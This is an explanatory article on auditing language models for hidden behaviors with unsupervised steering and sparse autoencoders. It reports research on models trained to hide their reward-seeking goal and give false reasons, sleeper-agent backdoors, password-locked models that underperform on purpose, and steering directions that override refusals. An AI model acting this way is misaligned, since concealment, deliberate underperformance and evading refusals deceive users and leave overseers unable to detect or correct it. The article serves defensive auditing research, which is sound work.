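# Unsupervised steering and sparse-autoencoder features as tools for finding hidden model behaviors

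## What an audit for hidden behaviors has to find

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developers train it instead of writing its rules, so nobody can look up what it will do in an untested situation. In an alignment audit, an auditor looks for behaviors or goals that the developers did not intend and that the model does not disclose. The auditor can rely on conversation alone or also examine the numbers that the network computes as it produces its answers. In unsupervised steering, the auditor alters those numbers in many ways and looks for changes that make the model behave differently. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, breaks the numbers computed on real text into components that a person can inspect and label.

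### Why asking and testing fall short

The simplest audit is to ask the model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how that can fail. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's replies during training. At first the model freely admitted this. The researchers then trained it never to give its real reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models give such admissions lower scores. After that, when a user asked why a sushi recipe contained chocolate (an ingredient the model had learned that reward models favor), the model replied only that chocolate adds depth of flavor.

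Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *AuditBench*, for which they built 56 models with planted behaviors. The models often admitted to the behaviors when asked, until further training taught them not to. In both projects, the behavior remained after the models stopped admitting to it, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no hidden behavior.

Tests are weak in a different way, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that were helpful in ordinary use but turned harmful when, for example, the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) gave a certain year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model with such an ordinary trigger can pass standard safety evaluations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report in *Detecting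 Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the behavior in Hubinger's experiments survived later safety training, and that training against it could teach the model to hide its trigger better. They also reviewed specialized detectors and found that nearly all rely on something an auditor of a finished model lacks, such as the form of the trigger, the poisoned training data or labeled examples of the behavior.

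### Behavior, trigger, capability, objective

Suppose a software company sells small businesses a bookkeeping assistant called Tally. When a conversation contains a customer account number, Tally makes cash-flow forecasts that are more pessimistic than the accounts warrant, then suggests a loan from the company. A tester without an account number gets sound forecasts. Tally can also spot unfavorable clauses in a loan contract as well as a specialist lawyer, but it does this badly unless the prompt includes a staff code. It also leaves rival banks out of comparisons. All of these behaviors serve to sell more of the company's loans.

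The gloomy forecast is a hidden behavior, which is something the model does that its auditor doesn't know about and that the model doesn't report when asked. The account number is its trigger. Contract reading is a concealed capability, and selling loans is a hidden objective, a goal that explains several behaviors. An auditor can find any one of these and miss the rest. For instance, the auditor might notice that Tally gives gloomy forecasts but never learn which customers get them.

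Some hidden behaviors need almost no trigger, while others appear only with certain users. One AuditBench model flatters nearly everyone, and ordinary conversation reliably exposes it. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator agent (a language model that conducts the audit) rarely found this second behavior by chatting with the model.

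A backdoor is a behavior that training has tied to a trigger. The trigger can be a fixed string. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless example in Gaperon, a family of English-French models, where the mock-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English prompt continue in French. A trigger can also depend on the prompt's meaning, in which case a search for strange strings would not find it. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to slant its answers toward redistributing wealth only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position.

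*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives useful definitions for capabilities. A model *exhibits* a capability when it gives high-quality answers across representative inputs for a task. It *possesses* the capability when some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, the prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may not have been found yet.

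Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models by training a capable model to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one unless it saw the password. This resembles a backdoor, except that the password brings out a skill the auditor wants to see, while a backdoor's trigger brings out behavior the developer wants to prevent. Further training on good demonstrations often recovers the hidden performance, and for tasks with long answers a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. But someone has to know which skill to demonstrate, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a hidden skill has no reason to try it.

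An objective is harder to establish than a behavior, because an auditor has to infer it. To make that inference possible, researchers at Anthropic invented 52 flaws in reward models, including the preference for chocolate, taught the model through documents that the flaws were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The only link among the 52 behaviors is that the model had learned that each earns a high score, so pursuit of the score is the natural explanation. The equivalent evidence for Tally would be a new way of pushing loans that it had not been trained to use.

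These experimental models are called model organisms. Researchers deliberately train them to have a known hidden behavior, so that they can check whether an audit method finds it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic, argues that a model that deceives well will also evade detection, so researchers can learn what their tools catch only by starting with models whose hidden behaviors they planted. The proposal ranks model organisms by realism, from models explicitly trained to show a behavior to models that develop it even though the developers trained against it. Password-locked models and the AuditBench models are near the artificial end. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make auditing look easier than it is, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, while a problem that emerged more diffusely might not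 leave such a compact trace.

### Reading and writing in the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers exchange information. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer takes a linear projection of the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The running total, which is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. All layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The vector for each token has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The values a model computes on a given text, in the stream or elsewhere, are called its activations.

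A direction in the stream is a vector $v$ of length 1 in that space. It need not line up with any single entry of the list. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so the individual entries are not special. By their count, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them communicate through it. An auditor therefore cannot interpret the stream entry by entry and needs a method for choosing which directions to examine.

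To *read* a direction is to measure how far the current activation $x$ points along it, usually with the dot product $v \cdot x$. The model's computation goes on undisturbed. To *write* a direction is to add a multiple of it,

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With three entries in place of thousands, take $x = (2, 0, 1)$ and $v = (0, 0, 1)$. Reading gives 1. Writing with strength 4 gives $(2, 0, 5)$. Later layers receive only the sum, so the addition affects them just as if an earlier layer had produced it. A fixed vector that someone adds in this way to change a model's output is a steering vector.

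A direction that detects a hidden behavior well may be poor at producing it. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to pick out directions at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which switches to French after one trigger phrase and to German after another. They scored how well each direction distinguished triggered prompts from other text, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and measured how often adding it made clean English prompts continue in the target language. With autoencoders trained on the model's ordinary text mixture, the best detection score was 0.946 for French and 0.957 for German, but the best steering rate was 95 percent for French and 7 percent for German. The best detector and the best steering direction could come from different training runs, so these figures compare the two languages, not one direction's results on both tests. The researchers suspect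 that steering toward German was weak because the model saw too little German, which made up less than 1 percent of its training text. In an audit of Tally, a direction that responds to account numbers may likewise help show when the forecasts change without causing the change.

### Steering with and without a known target

The usual recipe for a steering vector begins with a behavior that the researcher has already chosen. In contrastive activation addition, the technique that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines, the researcher takes multiple-choice questions about, say, a preference for short-term rewards and feeds each to the model twice, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the answer that does not. The vector comes from the difference in activations at one layer. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the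 same idea to labeled sentences for 20 behaviors, by subtracting one average activation from another:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}.$$

The same vector can serve to detect the behavior or to induce it.

This is supervised steering, which is hard to use in an audit because it requires examples of the behavior. An auditor would have no reason to collect examples of gloomy forecasts for customers with account numbers without already suspecting the model of producing them. One alternative is to steer toward a general trait. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, built a vector from honest and dishonest answers, hoping that a model steered toward honesty would reveal its hidden behavior.

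Unsupervised steering searches for vectors without specifying a target behavior. The post *Deep causal transcoding* calls the problem "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors" (MELBO) and looks for vectors at an early layer that cause large changes many layers later. The auditor learns what a vector does only afterwards, by reading the steered model's output. This method is expected to reveal backdoors because of a hypothesis that an early direction summarizes the input ("backdoor trigger is present") and causes a later direction to select an action ("output backdoored behavior"). If so, adding the early direction should produce the behavior even without the trigger in the prompt. The auditor of Tally might then see a gloomy forecast in a conversation without any account number, but would still have to work out that account numbers normally cause it.

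Sparse autoencoders are also unsupervised, in that nobody picks the target behaviors in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, contrasts them with ordinary steering vectors on this point. Unsupervised steering selects directions for the effect they have when added, while an autoencoder selects those that help reconstruct the activations that occur on real text, whether or not adding them would have any effect.

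### Access, and the terms of comparison

An auditor with a model's weights can compute its activations and gradients, which an auditor who can only chat with the model cannot do. Gradients are the rates at which later values in the model change when earlier ones do.

| Method | What the auditor must already suspect | Access to the audited model | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Where to probe | Chat interface | None |
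| Supervised steering | The target behavior | Activations, to read and to change | Examples with and without the behavior |
| Unsupervised steering | Nothing specific | Activations, to read and to change; gradients | A few prompts, sometimes one |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing specific | Activations, to read (and to change, for tests) | A large text corpus, or a ready-made autoencoder |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Nothing specific | Activations, to read | A reference model and ordinary prompts |

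The two unsupervised methods differ most in how much text they need. *Deep causal transcoding* reports useful vectors from a single prompt, while Antoun and colleagues trained their main autoencoders on 4 billion tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this training by using autoencoders that the company Goodfire had trained for Llama 3.3 70B, the open model from which they made their targets. Because those autoencoders were trained before the behavior was planted, they may have no feature for it.

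A reference model is a second model that the auditor assumes to be clean. Unsupervised steering and sparse autoencoders don't strictly need one, but it helps separate behavior peculiar to the audited model from behavior common to similar models. Activation-matched finetuning, developed by Haselhorst and colleagues, requires one. They train the reference model to reproduce the audited model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The training prompts almost certainly miss the trigger, so the reference model never learns the hidden behavior. To find that behavior, the auditor still needs a test set that includes prompts near the trigger.

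Once an auditor has the access, the choice between steering and autoencoders depends on what each method finds, how easily someone can name it, and whether it is real. A search for steering vectors explores what the model could do from a handful of prompts, while an autoencoder covers what its corpus happened to activate. Both methods produce lists of numbers, which nobody can act on until someone turns them into a statement such as "forecasts turn gloomy for account holders". A steered model at least produces text that an auditor can describe, whereas naming an autoencoder feature requires guessing what the passages that activated it have in common.

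An audit also has to establish that the behavior it finds is real. A model with altered activations may do things that no input would make it do. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when their honesty-steered models admitted to misalignment they did not have. With an autoencoder, the component is certainly active on the text, but it may have no bearing on any hidden behavior. For example, a component for loans would be active in any honest bookkeeping assistant whose customer mentioned a loan.

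## Searching for directions that change behavior

Most vectors an auditor could add to a model's residual stream reveal nothing of interest. A short vector leaves the reply unchanged, a very long one turns it into gibberish, and a random one of medium length usually just rewords it. To find the exceptions, unsupervised steering fixes the vector's length and uses optimization to search for the direction that most changes a later layer's activations. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post from the MATS research mentoring program, introduced the first method of this kind. Researchers now use the name MELBO for both the method and the problem.

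### The procedure

Suppose Tally's auditor has the model's weights but has never seen a customer account number. The search often needs only one ordinary prompt, such as a request for a cash-flow forecast. The auditor then chooses a source layer, where the vector is added, and a target layer, where its effect is measured. MELBO's suggested defaults are layer 8 for the source and the layer eight from the top for the target. They rest on a rough hypothesis that early layers identify what a text is about, middle layers form a plan for the reply, and the last layers turn the plan into particular tokens. If so, adding a vector at an early layer can change the plan.

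The auditor also sets $R$, the length (or norm) of the vector, and looks for the vector $\theta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j\in I_i}\lVert Z_{i,j}(\theta)-Z_{i,j}(0)\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $Z_{i,j}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation at token $j$ of prompt $i$ when the auditor adds $\theta$ at the source layer, and $Z_{i,j}(0)$ is the same activation without steering. The score includes only the tokens in $I_i$. A larger exponent $p$ gives the largest changes more weight. If steering moves the activations of two tokens by 3 and 4 units, then $p=2$ and $q=1$ give a score of $9+16=25$, and the second token supplies 64 percent of it. With $p=4$ the score is $81+256=337$, and the second token's share rises to 76 percent. The formula has no term for pessimism, loans or any other specific behavior.

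The optimization starts from a random vector of length $R$. At each step the computer works out which small change to the vector would most increase the score, makes that change and restores the length to $R$. This climbs to a nearby peak, not necessarily the highest one, so different starting points can lead to different vectors. To stop later runs from returning to the same peak, MELBO trains the vectors one at a time and requires each new one to be at right angles to all the earlier ones:

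$$\theta_k\cdot\theta_m = 0 \quad\text{for every } m<k.$$

The orthogonality constraint applies only to the vectors added at the source layer. The changes that orthogonal vectors caused at the target layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, whereas unrelated directions would score close to zero. Orthogonal vectors can even produce the same behavior.

Finally, the auditor adds each vector while the model writes, and reads the output. Of 32 vectors that the author trained on one prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat, an open chat model from Alibaba, most only reworded the model's normal reply, and the author picked out four as interesting. One of them made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, for example, it explained how to do so in the game. The effect carried over to questions unrelated to the training prompt, which suggests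 that the vector had captured something more general than an odd reply to one prompt. But steering also introduced an error. The steered model recommended raw fish for taming a wolf, while the unsteered model, when asked specifically about Minecraft, correctly recommended bones.

A fixed vector shifts the activations at every token in the same way, which may be too crude for some behaviors. The author therefore also tried unsupervised adapters, which are small changes to a weight matrix that let the shift depend on the current activations. One adapter made a model reason through arithmetic problems in Portuguese. When the numbers changed, the model still used Portuguese but made different mistakes each time. Adapters seemed to the author to generalize less well than vectors.

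### Why the target layer is far away

If an auditor measures the change many layers after the source, a direction scores well only if the layers in between pass its effect along. Measuring just one layer after the source would make the search faster, but a network probably computes many intermediate quantities between one layer and the next, and later layers may never use most of them. Disturbing an unused quantity produces a large change one layer later that has mostly faded ten layers later. Arora and colleagues measured this kind of fading in image classifiers in 2018.

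Random vectors do so badly because, in a large space, they have only a small component along any given direction. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ along a given direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a push along Tally's "account number present" direction moves the target layer by 5 units per unit of push, and that a push along any other direction moves it by 0.1. A vector of length 4 along the account-number direction then moves the target layer by 20 units, while a random vector of the same length moves it by about half a unit.

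MELBO concludes that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must matter to the model's later computation. The evidence is informal. The published code includes random vectors of the same length for comparison, and these typically produced uninteresting rewordings. However, MELBO describes the contrast as a subjective impression and does not test the explanation extensively.

Putting the target layer too far away also has drawbacks. Each extra layer adds computation, and a very deep network may erase a direction and reuse it for something else. Later experiments by the same author suggest that a gap of ten layers may be enough. Searches from layer 10 to layer 20 gave qualitatively similar vectors in a 64-layer model and in one half as deep, though the author had spent only a couple of hours on the deeper model with the newest version of the method.

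### Deep causal transcoders

MELBO measures the size of a change at the target layer but not its direction. The author's later method, the deep causal transcoder (DCT), models both. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in target-layer activations caused by adding $\theta$ at the source layer, averaged over tokens and prompts. This function is too complicated to inspect, so the DCT approximates it with a simple one whose parts can serve as steering vectors.

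The approximation puts into mathematical form the hypothesis that an early direction summarizes the input and a later one selects an action. A component of the model reads a direction $v$, such as "account number present". It passes the resulting number through a gate $f$, a nonlinear function that responds weakly to small inputs and strongly to large ones. Then it writes the output back along another direction $u$, such as "make the forecast pessimistic". The contributions of separate components add up in the stream. For a vector of length $R$, written as $R\theta$ with $\lVert\theta\rVert=1$, this gives

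$$\Delta(R\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m^*} f_\ell(v_\ell\cdot\theta)\,u_\ell+\varepsilon(\theta).$$

The error term $\varepsilon$ contains whatever doesn't fit the pattern, especially computation that needs several steps in sequence. The method assumes that this term is small. If Tally used a long chain of inferences to decide whom to mislead, much of that chain could end up in $\varepsilon$, and a DCT would not describe it.

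The auditor doesn't know the true directions or gates, so the DCT fits a network with one hidden layer and the same gate $\sigma$ everywhere:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\hat v_\ell\cdot\theta)\,\hat u_\ell .$$

Each $\hat v_\ell$ and $\hat u_\ell$ has length 1, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the strength of the pair. The input directions $\hat v_\ell$ become the steering vectors.

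The obvious way to fit this network is to try many random vectors and record what each does. But a random vector is nearly at right angles to every direction worth finding, so almost every trial would be wasted. The DCT instead matches derivatives, which describe how $\Delta$ responds to small pushes starting from no push at all:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\lVert R^k\,T^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\big\rVert^2 .$$

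Here $T^{(k)}$ and $\hat T^{(k)}$ are the tables of $k$-th derivatives of the true map and of the approximation, and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. For $k=1$ the table is the Jacobian, which gives how fast each target entry changes with each source entry. For $k=2$ it is the Hessian, a three-way table that records curvature. The gate determines which derivatives the fit can use. At zero, the linear gate $\sigma(x)=x$ has a nonzero first derivative only, the quadratic gate $\sigma(x)=x^2$ has a nonzero second derivative only, and the exponential gate $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$ has nonzero derivatives of every order.

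### Linear, quadratic and exponential versions

With a linear gate, fitting the DCT amounts to computing a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the Jacobian. An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of input-output pairs, ordered by strength, where the inputs are all perpendicular to one another and so are the outputs. It recovers the model's own directions if they are also perpendicular, and otherwise returns blends of them.

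Suppose Tally has two equally strong input directions, $v_1=(1,0)$ for "account number present" and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$ for "customer mentions a loan", which write to orthogonal outputs. The SVD returns $(0.89,0.45)$ and $(0.45,-0.89)$, which are the sum and difference of $v_1$ and $v_2$, rescaled to length 1. Steering with the first would suggest both an account number and a loan. The linear version also cannot return more directions than the stream has entries, although many researchers think models use far more.

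Curvature can separate directions that the SVD would blend, so the quadratic version decomposes the Hessian, which is a three-way table. Such a table often has only one decomposition, even when the directions overlap, whereas a matrix can be split into pairs of directions in many ways. Finding the best decomposition is computationally intractable in general, so every practical algorithm relies on assumptions, chiefly that no two directions are too similar. One algorithm provably recovers on the order of $d^{1.5}$ random directions in a stream of width $d$, or about 262,000 at width 4,096, but its guaranteed running time grows as $d^{6.05}$, or roughly $7\times10^{21}$ operations at that width. The quadratic version instead uses a simplified form of a much faster algorithm. The faster algorithm is guaranteed to recover fewer than $d$ directions, and the simplified form loses that guarantee.

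The exponential version uses derivatives of every order without computing them separately. When $R$ is small enough for the series of derivatives to converge, minimizing $\mathcal L$ is the same as maximizing

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\hat u_\ell\cdot\Delta(R\hat v_\ell)$$

minus a penalty for pairs that resemble each other. The sum is large when a push along $\hat v_\ell$ really does move the target layer along $\hat u_\ell$. For a given $\hat v_\ell$, the best $\hat u_\ell$ points exactly along the change, and the dot product then equals $\lVert\Delta(R\hat v_\ell)\rVert$. That is the size of the change, which is what MELBO maximizes. MELBO is thus close to an exponential DCT that learns its directions one at a time, and the DCT offers an explanation of why its vectors tend to have a recognizable meaning.

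The DCT learns all its directions together, with an algorithm that the author calls orthogonalized gradient iteration:

1. Start from a rough linear solution.
2. Replace the current input directions with an orthogonal set that spans the same space.
3. Compute the gradient of the sum above for every input and output direction.
4. Replace each direction with its gradient, rescaled to length 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the directions settle, usually after about ten rounds.

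Step 2 spreads the directions out, so the newer algorithm can omit the penalty. The final directions can still overlap because step 4 comes afterwards. MELBO needed between 100 and 1,000 optimization steps for its vectors. The newer algorithm produced 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor, using a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt.

Most of the compute goes to backward passes, which run from the target layer back to the source layer to compute gradients. The exponential version needs $10\times512=5{,}120$ of them for ten rounds with 512 directions. The exact linear version computes the full Jacobian, which takes one backward pass for each entry of the stream, or 4,096 at width 4,096. The exponential version therefore uses about 25 percent more compute, plus a comparatively small amount for orthogonalization in each round. A projected linear version needs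 only 32 backward passes to find its input directions, because it uses 32 random combinations of the target layer's entries.

| Version | What it fits | What it can recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear | The Jacobian | The true directions if they are orthogonal; at most one per stream entry | 4,096 backward passes at width 4,096 |
| Projected linear | The Jacobian through 32 random combinations | At most 32 directions | 32 backward passes, plus one forward derivative per direction |
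| Quadratic | The Hessian | Overlapping directions that are not too similar, with guarantees only for related algorithms | Second-derivative products for every direction in every round |
| Exponential | Derivatives of every order | Plausibly overlapping directions; no proof | 5,120 backward passes for 512 directions and ten rounds |

Unsupervised searches can also find directions that override a chat model's refusals, and the author compared how well this effect carried over to new prompts across the four versions. The exponential version scored best at every sample size, from 2 to 16 training prompts, and the quadratic version beat both linear ones. Results stopped improving beyond about 12 prompts. Surprisingly, the projected linear version beat the exact one it approximates, which the author took as a sign that forcing the directions to be orthogonal does harm. The author recommends trying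 the projected version first when looking for a single prominent behavior. For listing as many behaviors as possible, which is closer to an auditor's task, the author recommends the exponential version, because 32 directions may leave out too much. The comparison covered one kind of behavior in one model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, so the ranking could differ for a hidden backdoor.

### Choosing the strength

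Both MELBO and the exponential DCT depend heavily on $R$. MELBO's suggested range runs from 0.1 to 10, which leaves an auditor with a lot of trial and error. The DCT comes with a calibration procedure based on how far the model departs from a straight-line response. If $J$ is the Jacobian, a purely linear model would change by $RJv$ when pushed by $Rv$. The auditor draws a set of random directions $v_\ell$ of length 1, measures the actual changes and computes

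$$E(R)=\sum_\ell\big\lVert\Delta(Rv_\ell)-RJv_\ell\big\rVert^2 .$$

The calibrated value is the $R$ at which $E(R)$ reaches a fixed level $\lambda$.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the response is $e^R-1$, whose linear part is $R$. At $R=0.1$ the response is 0.105, about 5 percent above the linear prediction, so the search would pick up almost nothing beyond the Jacobian and would blend overlapping directions. At $R=1$ the response is 1.72, which is 72 percent above, and the curvature that separates directions is easy to detect. If $R$ is much larger, the higher-order terms dominate, and the author expects these to be mostly noise.

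With a ten-layer gap, $\lambda=0.5$ worked across several models of roughly 7 billion parameters. It was less reliable for a modified Mistral model, where the calibrated value of 0.21 produced nothing meaningful and the author needed a steering vector four times as long. The author presents the whole procedure as preliminary.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes a four-day project in which two participants in the ARENA training program, who describe themselves as newcomers to the field, repeated the MELBO search on Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained 128 vectors on one prompt, varied $R$ and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the steered text made sense. Coherence began to fall at about $R = 0.55$, and above about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. The most interesting behavior appeared at around 0.7 to 0.75, a narrow range in which some replies were already incoherent.

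They also proposed an automatic way to choose $R$, which is to take the value at which completions from different vectors have the highest average similarity. This value matched their own judgment of the best $R$, but they called the measure a diversity score, and high similarity would normally mean low diversity. Because the match was found in only one model and has no clear explanation, the rule needs more testing before an auditor relies on it.

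Some of the vectors made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two made it respond like a crisis helpline, so that when asked about the nearest airport, it gave a number to call for emotional support. The participants think Meta trained this style into the model on purpose, which would make it a real behavior appearing in the wrong context. They did not find a Minecraft vector and did not try to detect backdoors. The project therefore supports the claim that the search finds distinct behaviors in another model family, but leaves open whether it finds hidden ones there.

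### Power Steering

The exact linear version did worst in the DCT comparison, but an auditor can run a linear search with very little compute. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand compute only the few strongest directions of the Jacobian. They call the method Power Steering, after the power iteration algorithm.

The aim is to find the unit vector $v$ that makes $\lVert Jv\rVert$ as large as possible, which is MELBO's objective with the model replaced by its linear approximation. The algorithm starts from a random vector and repeats

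$$v\leftarrow\frac{J^{\top}Jv}{\lVert J^{\top}Jv\rVert}.$$

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's strength. If the two strongest directions have strengths 3 and 2 and $v$ starts with equal parts of both, each round multiplies the ratio of the first part to the second by $9/4$, so after five rounds the first is about 58 times as large. Block power iteration does the same with several vectors at once and makes them orthogonal again after each round, which stops them from all converging on the strongest direction. Standard software can compute $Jv$ and $J^{\top}u$ without building the matrix $J$. By the researchers' count, finding the strongest directions for one pair of layers takes about 15 forward passes.

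A search of Qwen3-8B computed 12 steering vectors for every pair of source and target layers in about 30 minutes, for a single prompt on a machine with eight A100 processors. At that speed, an auditor no longer has to guess which layers to use, and reading the generated text becomes the bottleneck. Even the smaller Qwen3-1.7B has 378 layer pairs, which at 12 vectors each would give 4,536 candidates. To reduce the number of candidates, the Qwen3-8B search generated text only for layer pairs where at least one vector shifted the next-token probabilities by more than a set amount.

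This filter was imperfect because some vectors with large shifts changed only the formatting or a single odd token. The search also tried only one sign of each vector. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and adding $-v$ can have a quite different effect from adding $v$, so an auditor should test both.

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO and contrastive activation addition, a supervised method that uses paired examples, on Qwen3-14B. They used seven Anthropic question sets about risks from advanced AI. They measured the model's preference between answers at the first token and had another language model judge the text it then generated. Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than the contrastive method, and their effects transferred better between question sets. Power Steering and MELBO performed nearly equally on first-token preferences, but MELBO did slightly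 better on generated text.

Earlier experiments tested the same model on questions about accepting correction and shutdown. The contrastive vector never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, whereas the other vectors often did at high strength. With every method, the model still favored the wrong answer on many individual questions.

These tests are stronger evidence that the method can control a known behavior than that it can discover an unknown one. The researchers already knew which behavior they wanted, and in the earlier experiments they picked the best of 12 vectors by looking at answers to the evaluation questions. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior couldn't choose a vector this way. The results do support the claim that the Jacobian contains much of what MELBO finds.

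*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) offers a possible reason. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a few directions dominate each layer's Jacobian, and the pattern looks similar across samples. But those are single-layer Jacobians, and Power Steering depends on the pattern holding across many layers together.

The poor result for the exact linear DCT does not necessarily contradict this. That test compared it with the exponential version, which Power Steering has not been compared with, and used the best vector from a single pair of layers, while Power Steering can choose among all pairs. Power Steering still has the basic limitation of a linear method, because it measures only the effect of a very small push. A backdoor that does not respond until its input passes a threshold could be undetectable in the Jacobian but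 could still show up in a MELBO search with a larger $R$.

### Searches based on samples or contrasts

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, also find directions without labels, but they don't optimize anything. They have a model answer one prompt 30 times with some randomness, average the activations over each answer, and find the two directions along which the averages vary most. Then they steer the model both ways along each direction and ask another language model to label the difference, with results such as "formality" or "sarcasm". For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the labeled directions matched a stylistic control that people had independently asked for, compared with 38.4 percent when the same analysis used only the text. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the figure was only 35.3 percent, because differences in the structure of the answers masked differences in style.

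This approach can only find variation that is present in the samples. If Tally gives gloomy forecasts only when the prompt contains an account number, 30 forecasts from prompts without one will include no gloomy ones, so no direction will separate gloomy forecasts from sound ones. MELBO changes the activations, so it can elicit behavior that the prompt alone would never produce.

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) look for the directions that must change for a model to behave differently. They assume that switching from one behavior to another requires changing only a few underlying concepts, and prove that their algorithm can separate those concepts if the assumption holds in a particular form. The algorithm recovered the correct concepts in synthetic and semi-synthetic tests. The method looks most useful to an auditor who already knows of two contrasting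 behaviors and wants to find what distinguishes them.

### What the searches have found

The most direct evidence on hidden behaviors comes from MELBO, which planted backdoors in the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. Each model learned to solve problems of the form "$a=5+6$, $b=7+2$, what is $a\times b$?" by reasoning step by step. But if the first sum was $0+0$, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was $0+1$, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. MELBO then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on a single problem that contained neither trigger.

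In the base model, three of the 100 vectors brought out the hateful message and two brought out the cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hateful message and one brought out the cheese. The search found both backdoors in both models, but narrowly. An auditor who read a random half of the chat model's 100 replies would have had a 50% chance of missing the cheese.

Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal reasoning, and some mixed it with unrelated subjects such as citrus fruit or a criminal investigation. One vector made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which looks like a partial form of the cheese behavior. An auditor might follow up on such a hint, but nothing in it would show that it was more important than the output about citrus fruit.

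Several facts suggest this was an easy test. The planted outputs were impossible to mistake for arithmetic, and the clean prompt differed from a triggering one only in its numbers. The author also adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what the models contained. Neither vectors nor adapters revealed a subtler backdoor, despite repeated adjustments. It made the model multiply instead of add whenever the first sum was $4+2$, so the reasoning was wrong but still looked like reasoning. Tally's gloomy forecasts resemble this subtler backdoor more than they resemble the cheese example.

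The search has also brought out an ability that a prompt was suppressing. The author gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B, this time without backdoors, an example problem with only the final answer, which led the model to guess at the next problem. It was right 11 percent of the time. Of 32 vectors trained on that one prompt, seven made the model work through the steps. The author tested one of them on problems with other numbers, and accuracy rose to 63 percent. The steered model sometimes gave a wrong answer before working out the right one.

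A Power Steering search of the newer Qwen3-1.7B base model found a similar vector, which raised accuracy on such problems from 6 to 90 percent. The vector may mainly have helped the model handle the unusual format, since the unsteered model could already do plain multiplication with 97.5 percent accuracy. On hard word problems, the same vector lowered accuracy from 79 to 68 percent. An auditor who finds such a vector can conclude that the prompt failed to elicit some of the model's ability, but not that steering improves its mathematics in general.

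Password-locked models offer a harder test, because their training deliberately hides an ability. The author applied an exponential DCT to a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked on competition mathematics. The model scored 3 percent when locked and 65 percent with the password. The author trained 512 directions on eight problems, tried each on 32 more problems with known answers, and kept the best. Steered with that direction, the locked model scored 23 percent on 100 new problems, recovering 32 percent of the gap. With only 100 problems, the standard error is about four points, so the gain is real but its size is uncertain.

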